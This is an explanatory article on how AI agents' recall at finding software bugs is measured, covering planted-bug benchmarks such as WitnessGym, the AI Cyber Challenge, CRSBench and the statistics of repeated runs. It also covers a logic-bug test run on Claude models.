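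Suppose a packed text began with a four-byte label that `unpack` reads and ignores. LAVA could add a line that makes `unpack` read outside its memory if the label equals one chosen number. The trigger input is a valid packed text with that number in the label. Each bug planted this way comes with a trigger, but the added code looks odd because a programmer would have no reason to compare an unused label with an arbitrary number.

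FixReverter, from 2022, produces more natural-looking bugs. Its developers studied fixes for past vulnerabilities and found recurring patterns, such as a check that stops a function before it does something dangerous. The tool searches other code for similar checks and removes them where an analysis of the code suggests that this will cause a fault. In the repaired library, it might remove `unpack`'s check for a missing last count. This produces only a likely bug, because another check may still protect the program. Somebody has to find a trigger input before the bug can serve as a fair test.

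### WitnessGym

In *WITNESSGYM*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) create a wider range of bugs, each with a guaranteed trigger. They add logging to every function in a project and run its existing tests to see which functions each test reaches. A coding agent then plants a bug in one of those functions, and they rebuild the project and rerun the test. They keep the bug only if the test passes on the original code and fails on the changed code. Otherwise, the agent gets up to two more attempts.

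For example, the repaired text-compression library might have a test that packs and unpacks 300 a's. The agent could reverse the condition that splits long runs, which would make the test fail. The test is then a witness, a piece of code that runs the program and exposes the bug. Qi and colleagues remove the test's contents before they evaluate any agent, but it still proves that a solution is possible. Because a test can check any result, this method also works for bugs that don't crash the program.

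The ten types of bug come from the examples for CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known faulty patterns. Some misuse a programming interface, for example by misspelling a function name so that Java silently uses a default function. Others let a missing value reach code that can't handle it. There are also logic bugs, such as reversed conditions, counters that skip an item, and list entries in the wrong position.

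Because CodeQL's examples are public, the planted bugs could look familiar to a model. The coding agent therefore rewrites the surrounding code in one, three, five or ten steps. It may move a calculation into a helper function, pass a value through an extra container, or restrict the bug to rare inputs. After each step, the original test must still expose the bug.

The result is 1,300 cases in six Java projects for about $16,500, or roughly $13 per case including failed attempts. About 63% of the candidates passed all the checks. Many of the cases are similar. Reversed conditions account for 688 of the 1,300, and some cases are the same planted bug disguised in different ways.

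WitnessGym tests whether an agent can reproduce a described bug, not whether it can discover one. The agent receives the bug's type, description and location in the code, and has to write a test that exposes it. To do this, it must work out the right input, the necessary program state and the check that reveals the fault. In half of the runs, the agent also received a list of the functions that the original test had reached. Qi and colleagues ran six combinations of scaffold and model on a random sample of 900 cases, with at most three attempts per case.

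| Scaffold and model | Without the function list | With the function list | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 67.1% | 70.7% | 68.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.1% | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.0% | 49.8% | 47.9% |
| OpenCode, GLM-4.7 | 44.2% | 47.6% | 45.9% |
| OpenHands, Devstral-2-123B | 30.2% | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| OpenCode, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 17.1% | 19.3% | 18.2% |

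Even when given the bug's location, the best agent failed on nearly a third of the cases. The function list raised every agent's score by 2.2 to 4.7 percentage points. Developers have since released stronger models than any in the table, so the scores don't show what current agents can do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also planted and disguised the bugs, which might have given it an advantage. It still came second, but the experiment can't show how it would have done on bugs from another source.

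The scores also depend on how Qi and colleagues built the cases. In a set of 400 reversed conditions, they varied the number of disguising steps and the number of functions that the original test reached. With the function list, GPT-5.4 exposed 80% of the bugs after one disguising step and 59% after ten. It exposed 80% when the test reached at most 40 functions and 52% when it reached more than 120. Someone who builds a benchmark from planted bugs can therefore make it harder or easier, so a score of 68.9% can be interpreted only alongside those settings.

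Even with planted bugs, a model may still get some help from memory. Nobody has published the planted bug before, but the model may remember the original code of a well-known project and notice the change. With network access, an agent could download the original and compare the two. Qi and colleagues have also released their 1,300 cases, so future models may train on them. But the researchers can make new cases with the same method, which is easier than waiting for maintainers to fix more bugs.

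### Do planted bugs look like real ones?

Shi and colleagues argue that synthetic bugs are easy to grade but are rarely as deep as real ones or require inputs that are as hard to construct. They offer no measurements to support this. Planted bugs may also look artificial, which would let an agent spot them without understanding what the program should do.

Qi and colleagues tested how artificial their bugs look. They matched each of 700 planted bugs with a historical bug from the same project that involved a change of similar size. They then showed two language models, GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the code changes that introduced each pair of bugs, without indicating their origin, and asked which change was more realistic. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order. A model that could not tell the difference would pick the historical change about half the time.

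GPT-5.6-Terra picked the historical change in 51.6% of its judgements and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 52.1%. Qi and colleagues had decided to treat historical changes and planted bugs as indistinguishable if the 90% confidence interval lay entirely between 45% and 55%, and both results met this condition. To check that the models could recognise artificial code at all, the researchers added needless helper functions, wrappers or strange comments to 100 planted bugs. GPT-5.6-Terra then picked the historical change in 92% of its judgements and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 84.5%.

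This is good evidence against the claim that planted bugs are always easy to recognise, but it is limited. When the two changes swapped places, the judges picked a different one in about a third of the pairs. That could mean the changes look alike, or that the models are poor judges of anything less obvious than a strange comment. No human programmers took part. The judges also saw only the changed code, whereas an agent looking for bugs can compare it with the rest of the project.

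Matching by size also means that the historical changes in the comparison were probably much larger than usual. In the set of 400 reversed conditions, the change that introduced a bug averaged 65 lines after one disguising step and 244 after ten, while the median fix in CyberGym changes only seven. The measures and programming languages differ, but those differences probably don't explain so large a gap. The planted bugs may therefore resemble real bugs from large changes but differ from the typical one.

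The comparison also doesn't show whether planted bugs are as hard to find as real ones. They may be easier, because every bug that Qi and colleagues select for WitnessGym makes one of the project's existing tests fail. A developer who ran the tests would notice such a bug immediately, whereas real bugs that survive until a release are mostly ones the tests missed. The disguising steps make a planted bug harder to expose, but they can't turn it into one that the project's developers didn't think of.

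### The planted bugs of the AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge was a larger test of discovery, run from 2023 to 2025 by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final, seven teams' systems searched open-source C and Java programs for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scored programs contained 63 vulnerabilities. The organisers wrote most of them by hand, basing them on past bugs, so that the language models could not have seen them in training. A few were real bugs that nobody had yet disclosed.

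After the competition, Zhang and colleagues measured how many of the 63 vulnerabilities an ordinary fuzzer could find. They ran it three times, for up to six hours each, only on harnesses known to lead to a bug. They counted a vulnerability as found if any run found it.

| Language | Vulnerabilities | The fuzzer found | Only the teams' systems found | Neither found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
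| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Both | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

The fuzzer found more than half, which seems to confirm that planted bugs are shallow. But the organisers deliberately made the bugs in some of the C programs easy to find, because they meant those programs to test whether the systems could repair bugs and recognise duplicates. Real bugs in benchmarks are not necessarily deeper by this measure, since fuzzers found every bug in ARVO and therefore most of those in CyberGym. Those fuzzers had years to search, though, compared with hours for the one in this experiment.

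People can plant bugs that simple methods miss, since 22 of the vulnerabilities were found only by the teams' systems. Triggering some of these required a correctly structured document, such as a PDF with an embedded form. Others required meeting a mathematical condition or supplying an input that the program would first decompress. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the teams' success on these bugs to language models. One team added only language models to ordinary fuzzing and found several bugs that the fuzzer had missed.

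But 15 of the 22 came from tasks in which the systems received the code change that contained the bug. The changes with planted bugs were 163 to 1,407 lines long, in programs that often had more than 100,000 lines. A system still had to find the fault within the change and write an input that triggered it, but did not have to search the whole program. Recall on such tasks would overstate how well a system finds bugs that have been in the code for years.

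Some of the planted bugs were also easy to recognise. At least three were backdoors, hidden ways into a program, and the organisers had labelled them with the word "flag", as in a hacking puzzle. A model that reads the code could spot the label without understanding the fault. But the fuzzer missed two of the three, because one required a specially structured network message and the other could be triggered only when a mathematical condition was met. A bug can look artificial in the code and still be hard to trigger, so the two complaints about planted bugs need separate tests.

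Planting several bugs close together causes problems because one bug can make others easier or harder to find. Five of the 63 bugs were the same mistake repeated in a single large function of the program shadowsocks, so a system that found one could easily find the others. In PDFBox, which processes PDF files, the organisers put six bugs behind one harness, and one that made the program hang kept stopping the search before it could reach others.

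The systems also found 25 previously unknown real bugs in ten projects, so they can clearly do more than recognise planted ones. But nobody knows how many other real bugs those projects contained, so the systems' recall on real bugs can't be calculated or compared with their results on planted ones.

A direct comparison would measure the same agents' recall on planted and real bugs in the same programs, with the same hints and budget. Neither Qi and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report one. Some benchmarks, such as CRSBench, contain both kinds of bug, but that doesn't allow a fair comparison if the planted bugs are in different programs or are easier to trigger. Without a controlled comparison, an agent's recall on real bugs could be higher or lower than its recall on planted ones, and the agent that finds the most planted bugs may not find the most real ones.

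## How does recall change when an agent is run again?

Two runs of the same agent on the same code, with the same prompt and budget, usually produce different lists of bugs. Measured recall therefore depends on whether researchers count one run or combine several. Single-run recall is the average share of the reference set of known bugs that one run finds, while union recall is the share that at least one of several runs finds. For one agent on the benchmark CRSBench, single-run recall was 63% and union recall over three runs was 80%.

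### Why two runs differ

A language model writes its output in small pieces, one after another, usually picking each at random from several likely ones. In an agent, an early difference can change everything that follows. In one run on the text-compression library, the agent might open the file with `pack` first and notice that each count has to fit into one byte. In another, it might start with `pack_file`, use up its budget on the memory fault there and never check the counts.

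The model can also judge the same code differently each time. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) scanned an old version of Pillow, a Python library for images, ten times with the model GPT-5 mini. Their scaffold first selects suspicious places in the code using fixed rules rather than a language model, so all ten runs judged the same 8,115 places. Each run reported between 125 and 147 of them as faulty. Together the runs reported 243 different places, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. When a run left out a place that another run had reported, the model had nearly always examined it and judged it harmless.

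How much an agent's findings vary between runs depends on the system. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran 24 combinations of model and scaffold twice each on the code of a program in commercial use. Depending on the combination, an average run found 68% to 91% of what the two runs found together. *Mjolnir* (2026), which describes an agent system for finding vulnerabilities in the firmware of security chips, reports five runs with Gemini 3.8 Flash. These runs found 25 distinct issues, 16 of which came up only once.

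These numbers count reports, which can include false alarms. How recall changes with repeated runs depends on the chance that a run finds each known bug.

### From one run to many

Suppose the reference set contains N bugs, and let pᵢ be the chance that a single run finds bug number i. The expected single-run recall is the mean of these chances:

single-run recall = (1/N) × Σ pᵢ

A run misses bug i with probability 1 − pᵢ. If the runs do not influence each other, all k of them miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, and at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. Averaging over the bugs gives the expected union recall:

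union recall after k runs = (1/N) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

The formula still holds if finding one bug makes another easier or harder to find within the same run, but it fails if the agent carries notes from one run into the next.

Suppose a library has ten known bugs. An agent has a 0.9 chance of finding each of four easy bugs, a 0.3 chance of finding each of three harder ones, and no chance of finding the last three. One run finds 4 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.3 = 4.5 bugs on average, so single-run recall is 45%. After three runs, the agent has almost certainly found the four easy bugs, and its chance of having found each harder one is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. On average, three runs together find about six bugs.

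| Runs | Union recall in the example | Union recall if every bug had a chance of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 55% | 70% |
| 3 | 60% | 83% |
| 5 | 65% | 95% |
| 10 | 69% | 99.7% |
| Unlimited | 70% | 100% |

The example has a recall ceiling of 70%, because no number of runs will find the last three bugs. The right-hand column gives the union recall predicted from single-run recall alone, as if all bugs were equally hard. This prediction is too high because a second run mostly finds the easy bugs again. After two runs, the difference between the columns is exactly the variance of the pᵢ, here 0.1485, or about 15 percentage points. For any given single-run recall, equal difficulty produces the highest possible union recall, so a measured union recall far below the prediction is a sign that the bugs differ greatly in difficulty.

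The ranking of two agents can therefore reverse as the number of runs grows. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) illustrates this with three hypothetical problems. On each try, one system has a 0.1%, 70% and 90% chance of solving them, and the other has a 5%, 10% and 25% chance. With one try per problem, the first system solves 53% on average and the second 13%. With twenty tries, the first solves 67% and the second 84%, because the first still almost never solves its hardest problem.

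This also happens with real agents. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) planted vulnerabilities in real repositories and gave agents one hour to find and repair them. The agents received a description of the threats to each system but no hint about the weakness, and each agent attempted each of the 250 tasks four times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 64.2% of its attempts and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 57.6%. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 73.6% of the tasks at least once, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. GPT-6 Astra solved 138 tasks on all four attempts and another 44 on some of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 92 tasks on all four attempts and another 92 on some, so it gained more from trying again.

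### Estimating union recall

In practice, researchers don't know the pᵢ, only that cᵢ of their n runs found bug i. If they have ten runs and want the union recall after three, they can estimate it by averaging over every possible choice of three runs from the ten. This is better than using only the first three runs, because that result would depend heavily on which runs happened to come first.

Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Of these choices, C(n − cᵢ, k) contain no run that found bug i. The estimated chance that k runs find it is therefore

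1 − C(n − cᵢ, k) / C(n, k)

and the average of this over all bugs is the estimated union recall. Take a bug that two of ten runs found. There are 120 ways to choose three runs, and 56 of them avoid both successful ones, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced this estimate to score models that write short programs. The estimated quantity is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes the tests. Kulal and colleagues had used pass@k in 2019, but generated only k attempts per problem, which makes the result vary a lot. Chen and colleagues generated 200 attempts per problem instead.

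They also proved that the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. Any particular choice of k runs has a probability of (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ of containing no success, so the share of choices with no success also averages (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. Putting the observed rate cᵢ/n into the formula for union recall instead gives results that are too low on average. For the bug that two of ten runs found, this method gives 1 − 0.8³, or 49%.

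The estimate works only up to the number of runs that researchers have made. A bug that no run found contributes zero to it, whether each run's true chance of finding the bug is zero or 5%. Estimating recall for more runs requires extrapolation. Wu and colleagues used the number of places that their scaffold had reported only once or twice in Pillow to estimate how many it had not yet reported. They estimated that it would eventually report about 302 places, compared with 243 after ten runs.

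Their check with known bugs shows that that number is far from a count of Pillow's vulnerabilities. Developers later disclosed and fixed 21 vulnerabilities that were present in the scanned version. A typical run reported one of them, and all ten runs together reported four. The scaffold passed only five of the 21 to the model. It never selected 14, eight of them because no rule covered that type of weakness, and a filter discarded the other two. For those 16 vulnerabilities, pᵢ is zero, so union recall could never exceed 24%, even though each new run kept adding reports.

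A recall ceiling applies to one agent, and a different agent may find bugs that the first cannot. On CWE-bench, the three best agents solved 198, 197 and 193 of the 250 tasks over four attempts each. Together they solved 226. Galea Curmi and Wilde confirmed 265 security faults across their 24 combinations of model and scaffold, and the most productive combination found 60.4% of them in its two runs.

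### What happened on CRSBench

*CRSBench* (2026), from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), is a benchmark for automated systems that find and repair vulnerabilities. It contains 315 bugs in 124 C, C++ and Java projects. According to OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026), some of its cases come from the AI Cyber Challenge and others from Team Atlanta, which won that competition.

The reference set contains 195 planted bugs and 120 real ones. Planted bugs make up 104 of the 123 bugs in C and C++ and 91 of the 192 in Java. The main comparison of bug finders covers 304 of the 315 bugs. OpenSSF doesn't publish how many of those 304 are planted, but the share must be between 61% and 64%, since only 11 bugs are missing. It also doesn't publish separate scores for planted and real bugs.

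OpenSSF compared a fuzzer with an agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold with basic instructions. Both used harnesses with sanitizers, ran on the same hardware, and had three runs per task. Each run could last up to eight hours, and the agent could spend up to $30 per run on its language model. The first two rows of the table give the scores from OpenSSF's *CRSBench Results*. The last row is calculated from the first, using the formula for equally hard bugs.

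| | Fuzzer | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 227 of 921 (24.6%) | 579 of 921 (62.9%) |
| Bugs found at least once | 80 of 304 (26.3%) | 244 of 304 (80.3%) |
| Predicted share found at least once if all bugs were equally hard | 57% | 95% |

Three runs for each of 304 bugs would make 912 runs, not 921. OpenSSF does not explain the extra nine runs, but they could not change the agent's single-run recall by as much as one percentage point.

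The agent missed 60 bugs in all three runs, but would have missed about 16 if all the bugs had been equally hard. It found the other bugs in about 79% of the runs on average. Its chance of finding a bug therefore varies widely, from well above the average of 63% for many bugs to zero or nearly zero for others.

The fuzzer's results are even more uneven across bugs. It found its 80 bugs in about 95% of the runs, and its second and third runs added less than two percentage points to its recall, compared with 17 for the agent. This is probably because a fuzzer finds most of the bugs it can within eight hours, and the rest require conditions that its inputs almost never meet.

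Over three runs, the agent found 74 of the fuzzer's 80 bugs and another 170 that the fuzzer never triggered. Neither found the remaining 54 bugs. Adding the fuzzer to the three runs thus raises recall only from 80% to 82%. But the fuzzer needs no language model, while the agent's language model cost an average of $17.07 per run.

CRSBench's two rates aren't enough to determine how high the agent's recall would go with more runs. The agent might have a 78% chance of finding each of 81% of the bugs and no chance of finding the rest. Or it might have an 82% chance of finding each of 74% of the bugs and a 10% chance of finding each of the rest. Both assumptions match the two published rates to within half a percentage point, but after ten runs, recall would be 81% under the first and 91% under the second. Only more runs on the bugs that the agent missed could show which assumption is closer to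 the truth.

### What researchers need to report

Readers can compare two recall scores only if they know how many runs each covers and whether it is an average or a union. A cost listed with a score has to cover the same number of runs. In a smaller CRSBench test with 51 vulnerabilities, Claude Opus 4.6 found 92% of them in the union of three runs. OpenSSF lists a cost of $10.91 beside that score, but this is the average per vulnerability for one run, and three runs cost about $33.

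A cheap model can make many attempts for the price of one attempt by an expensive model. In CWE-bench, an attempt by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs $0.04 and one by GPT-6 Astra costs $3.87. Four attempts by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.16 and solve 73.6% of the tasks at least once, while a single attempt by GPT-6 Astra solves 64.2%. Comparing the models on single attempts is accurate, but it would mislead someone with a fixed budget.

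However, a union counts a success whenever any attempt succeeds, and the user still has to be able to tell which one did. When Chen and colleagues tested models on writing programs, their best model solved 37.7% of problems on the first attempt, and at least one of 100 attempts was correct for 77.5% of problems. When they used the model's own confidence to choose one of the 100 without seeing the test results, the choice was correct for only 44.5%. A sanitizer makes this choice easy for memory faults, but someone looking for logic bugs may have no such check and have to read every report.

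The same problem can arise within one run if an agent may submit several answers. If the grader reports whether each submission matches a known bug, ten submissions in one run amount to ten attempts with an oracle that no real user has. Researchers should report how many submissions they allowed and what feedback the agent received. Sanitizer output is fair feedback because anyone can run a sanitizer.

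Recall also depends on whether each run targets one bug or a whole repository. If a run has a budget of $30, an agent that gets a separate run for each of ten bugs in a library can spend $300, while one that searches the library once for all ten can spend $30. CRSBench's published costs suggest that each run targeted a single bug. At $17.07 each, 921 runs cost about $15,700, and OpenSSF's figures put the repair and end-to-end tests at another $5,600. The total of $21,300 is close to the $21,000 that OpenSSF reports for all use of language models. If each run did target a single bug, the agent's 62.9% recall is not comparable with that of an agent that gets one $30 run per project.

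Some researchers rerun an agent only on the cases it failed. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), an agent tried to reproduce 100 known bugs in the Linux kernel. It reproduced 56 in one run and 52 in another, for a total of 63 different bugs. The researchers then reran the remaining 37 cases, and the agent reproduced one more in the third run and none in later runs. This method measures union recall with fewer attempts, but the later runs contain only hard cases, so averaging them with the first two would make single-run recall look far too low.

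Refusals also need a separate count. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues score an attempt as a failure if the model's provider declines the request, for example because a safety filter blocks it. That is reasonable for a test of what customers can use, but if a filter blocks a task every time, the agent's chance of success is zero however easy the vulnerability is to find.

### False alarms add up too

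The formula for union recall also applies to false alarms. If each of many possible false alarms has a small chance of appearing in a run, the number of distinct false alarms grows almost in proportion to the number of runs, while the number of known bugs found levels off.

For *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) scanned ten small JavaScript programs five times with each of five Claude configurations. Their reference set is 44 findings from a scanner that their employer, Snyk, sells, so a report that doesn't match may still be correct. Of the 158 matching findings, counted separately for each configuration, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 reports that didn't match, 80 appeared only once.

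By these counts, running all five configurations once produced 71 unmatched reports on average, and running them five times produced 161 different ones. The number of matching findings grew by at most 14% over the same five runs, so the share of distinct reports that matched the reference set fell from about two thirds to a half. The effect varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort produced 60 unmatched reports, 37 of which came up only once, while Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort produced five, all of which came up at least twice.

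Repetition is weak evidence that a report is correct, as two of Tal and colleagues' programs show. In one, all 25 scans by the models reported that an attacker could insert commands into a database query, but the function only printed the query and never sent it to a database. In the other, all 25 scans reported the same type of fault, and it was probably real, although Snyk's scanner had missed it. A rule that keeps only the reports that appear in several runs would accept both of these, and it would discard real bugs that a run finds only occasionally.

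*From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) scores agents that attack test systems on both the findings and the false alarms they accumulate over three runs. It concludes that false alarms may make repeated runs impractical for some agents. Researchers who report union recall should therefore also give the number of distinct reports after the same number of runs, because a person would have to check each one.

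### Putting an interval on recall

A recall score is uncertain because the agent would score differently if it were run again or tested on other bugs of the same kind. Researchers can estimate both effects by resampling their data, a method called the bootstrap.

Evaluators can estimate how much recall would vary with different runs and different bugs by resampling their results. They start with a table that has a row for each of the N bugs and a column for each of the n runs, with a 1 where the run found the bug and a 0 where it did not. They draw N rows at random, allowing repeats, and then draw n results from each of those rows in the same way. They calculate recall from the new table, repeat the procedure several thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. This range is usually slightly too wide, because a bug's results already reflect the luck of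 its runs and redrawing them adds that luck again, but a range that ignores the choice of bugs can be much too narrow.

In the ten-bug example with three runs, the 45% recall would have a margin of about 11 percentage points in either direction if the agent were run again on the same bugs. If the bugs could change as well, the margin would grow to about 26 points, for an interval of 19% to 71%. Many runs can't make up for having few bugs. With 100 runs instead of three, the margin would still be 24 points, while with 300 bugs of the same mix and three runs each, it would be about 5.

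OpenSSF gives no confidence intervals for CRSBench. If its 304 bugs were a random sample, the interval for the 80.3% that the agent found at least once would be about 76% to 85%. For the single-run recall of 62.9%, treating all 921 runs as independent gives a margin of about 3 percentage points, which is too narrow because the runs come in groups of three on the same bug. Accounting for this grouping widens the margin to 4 to 5 points, depending on how the successes were distributed across bugs.

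Resampling has to match how researchers collected the data. If one run searches a whole repository, they should draw entire runs, because finding one bug may affect whether the agent finds the others. Bugs from the same project may also resemble each other, like the five copies of one mistake in shadowsocks, in which case researchers should draw whole projects instead of single bugs.

Union recall needs a different method because resampling the runs would make it too low. Drawing three times with replacement from a set of three runs gives three different runs only 22% of the time, and a run drawn twice adds no new bugs. Researchers can avoid this bias by calculating the unbiased estimate for each bug from all its runs and then resampling only the bugs, although the interval then leaves out any chance variation that affects a whole run at once.

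To compare two agents, researchers should score both on the same resampled bugs and calculate a confidence interval for the difference between their scores. The top four agents in CWE-bench are within 2.9 percentage points of each other on single attempts, and the margin of error for each is about 5 points. Gemini 4 Argon leads on the 100 public tasks, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder tie for first on the 150 private ones. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never solved, so a different selection of tasks could have reversed their order.

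## How many known logic bugs in libraries do models rediscover?

CyberGym and FuzzingBrain-Bench credit an agent only for crashes, so they can't measure how well it finds logic bugs. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published a test that uses only logic bugs, 21 in total. Claude Mythos 5 found at most 11 of them with any one method when it was given only the source code. When the researchers also told it which rule the code should obey, it found all 21 with its best method.

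### The bugs and the task

The 21 bugs became public between 2016 and 2026, and developers have since fixed them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* that nine come from the database SQLite, eight from image-png, which reads and writes PNG images, and the rest from two compression libraries, zstd (three) and Brotli (one). The image-png library is written in Rust, which Hellerstein gives as an example of a language that prevents memory bugs by refusing to compile programs that could contain them. Most of the bugs left in such a library are therefore likely to be logic bugs, which may explain why so many of the 21 come from image-png.

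In each run, the agent receives the source code of the buggy version and may submit up to 1,000 inputs. After the run, the grader compares the buggy and fixed versions and counts the bug as found if any input produces a different return value or output. Each method gets three runs per bug, and the bug counts as found if any of them finds it.

The agent can't use the grader to learn which of its guesses was right, because scoring happens after the run. But the grader doesn't penalize wrong guesses, so the score doesn't measure precision.

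The score also counts a bug as found if any of three runs finds it. A method that finds 11 bugs succeeded in 11 to 33 of its 63 runs, so its single-run recall could be between 17% and 52%.

### Four ways to search

In agentic code review, the agent reads the source code, works out which rules the code should follow and tries to break them. Anthropic's researchers expect language models to be good at this because the models can infer what code is meant to do, form hypotheses about faults and test them.

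*Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) explains informal correctness proofs, in which the agent tries to prove that the code obeys a rule, and every failure points to a possible bug. For the invented text-compression library, the agent might try to prove that unpacking a packed text returns the original. It could argue that `pack` writes each letter with the length of its run, and that `unpack` repeats the letter that many times. This holds only if the stored count equals the length of the run. The code doesn't limit runs to 255 letters, so the proof fails at that step, and the agent knows to try a longer run.

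These proofs are informal because no software checks them. By contrast, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes formal proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A mistake in an informal proof can make an agent overlook a bug, but it can't earn the agent credit, because the agent still has to submit an input that works. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain that formalising code is a good way to find bugs because it forces a model to reason explicitly about behaviour and assumptions. They add that finding bugs this way doesn't prove the code is correct. Both points seem to apply to informal proofs too.

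In assisted fuzzing, the model writes the checks and a fuzzer generates the inputs.

Symbolic execution runs a program on unknown values instead of concrete data. An engine records the conditions that lead to each path through the code, and a solver looks for an input that meets them. For a run of unknown length n, `pack` stores the remainder of n divided by 256. The solver would look for an n that differs from this remainder, and the smallest is 256. The main difficulty is the number of paths. In a 300-letter text, each letter after the first either continues a run or starts a new one, which already gives 2²⁹⁹ combinations.

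The table gives the number of bugs, out of 21, that Claude Mythos 5 found with each method.

| Method | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13, of which the engine confirmed 2 |

Anthropic concludes that the simplest methods worked best. Fuzzing found only one bug even when the model knew the invariant, so the lack of an oracle can't be the only obstacle. The fuzzer must also generate an input that breaks the invariant, and such inputs may be rare. Developers of popular libraries often use fuzzers, so the logic bugs that reach users may be the ones that fuzzers tend to miss.

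The score of 1 out of 21 applies to the fuzzing set-up in this test, and an expert who spent days on each library might do better. matklad, whose fuzzer found the wrong match in Rust's regular-expression library, advises programmers to treat any bug their fuzzer misses as a fault in the fuzzer and fix that fault. He admits that his own success is weak evidence, because he knew which bug he was looking for and that a fuzzer could find it.

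The 13 bugs in the last row are weak evidence of how well symbolic execution works. According to Pogorelec, the model found them while reading the source code, and the engine confirmed only two. *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the test, gives the 13 without this detail, which makes symbolic execution look much better than it was. The blind score of zero is puzzling, because the same model found 11 bugs when it simply reviewed the code. Perhaps operating the engine left less time for reading, or the blind count includes only bugs that the engine confirmed.

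### What is it worth to know the rule?

Knowing the invariant raises the number of bugs found by code review from 11 to 20 and the number proved from 8 to 21. Once Mythos 5 knew the invariant, it could write a working trigger input for every bug in the set. All 21 bugs can therefore be triggered, and difficulty in constructing inputs probably explains few of the failures without the invariant.

However, an invariant usually also reveals where to look. An agent told that converting a date to text and back must return the same date would go straight to the date functions, even in a program as large as SQLite. The gap between the blind and informed scores therefore reflects both the difficulty of working out the rule and the difficulty of finding the relevant code. Researchers could separate the two with a third setting that gives the agent the file but not the rule.

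When given the invariant, agents found 13 more bugs with proofs and nine more with code review. Proofs probably gained more because a proof needs a statement to prove. An agent without the invariant may choose a rule that the code obeys, prove it correctly and miss the bug. A reviewer can notice that something looks odd before knowing which rule it breaks. Tolmach and Klaus make the related point that as formal proofs become easier to write, the hard part becomes specifying what to prove.

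Some of the gap may also come from the grading. As on CyberGym, a blind agent usually scores nothing for a bug other than the intended one, so in some of the failed blind runs the agent may have spent its effort on real bugs that didn't count. This probably mattered, because Antipov reports that the models and methods together found 316 other bugs in the old versions, 15 times as many as the reference set contains. Of these, 189 were already known or fixed, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127 to the developers.

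According to Faisal, Anthropic's researchers conclude that recent models can identify logic bugs without human guidance or specialised tools. Fuzzing and symbolic execution both did far worse than the simpler methods, which strongly supports the claim about tools. But guidance clearly helped, since Mythos 5 found nearly twice as many bugs by code review when someone had already worked out which rule to check.

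### Results for different models

Anthropic also tested blind code review with nine models. The table lists scores for three of them that Pogorelec names, for Claude Opus 5.5 (from Antipov), and for Mythos 5 (from the comparison of methods).

| Model | Bugs found | Union recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 of 21 | 5% | 1% to 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 of 21 | 24% | 11% to 45% |
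| Claude Mythos 5 | 11 of 21 | 52% | 32% to 72% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13 of 21 | 62% | 41% to 79% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 15 of 21 | 71% | 50% to 86% |

The intervals come from a standard formula and treat the 21 bugs as a random sample of similar bugs. Each interval contains every true detection rate p that is compatible with the observed score. For Mythos 5.2, these are the values that satisfy

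|15/21 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/21)

The right-hand side is 1.96 times the standard error of a score on 21 bugs if the true rate is p. At p = 50%, both sides are about 0.21, so 50% is the lower limit.

All the models searched for the same bugs, so two models can be compared using only the bugs that one found and the other missed. If the two were equally good, each of those bugs would be equally likely to have been found by either model. Mythos 5.2 found ten more bugs than Opus 4.5. Published totals don't show which bugs each model found, but however their lists overlap, two equally good models would differ by at least this much less than 5% of the time. The difference between these models on this set is therefore unlikely to be luck.

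The smaller differences could easily be luck. Mythos 5.2 found two more bugs than Opus 5.5. Even if it found every bug that Opus 5.5 found, both extra bugs would go to the same model half the time by chance. Mythos 5's blind scores were 11 for code review and eight for proofs. Even if code review found every bug that proofs found, all three extra bugs would go to the same method a quarter of the time by chance. The test therefore can't settle which method is better when the agent doesn't know the invariant.

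### Did the models remember the bugs?

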